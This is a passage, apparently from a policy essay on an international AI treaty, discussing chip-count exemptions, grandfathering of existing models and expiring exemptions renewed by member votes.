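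Small users could be exempt altogether. The IAEA's one-kilogram exemption for plutonium applies to a whole country, so a government cannot exempt a kilogram in each of fifty laboratories. The MIRI draft's 16-chip allowance applies to each cluster. A national cap on the total number of exempt chips would make it harder for a developer to split a large project into many small ones.

Countries could also keep using their existing models, as in the MIRI draft, if they protected them from theft and did not train them further. This exemption would apply to particular models and would not let the leading countries build anything more dangerous. If the members ever relaxed the limits, newer models would overtake the exempt ones.

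If a leading power insisted on a wider exemption, the agreement could give it an expiry date. The exemption could lapse after two years unless the members voted to renew it, a rule modeled on the snapback in the 2015 Iran deal. A country with a veto could then block a renewal but could not use its veto to prolong an exemption. The United States and China might agree to renew each other's exemptions, so renewal should also need the votes of most other members.
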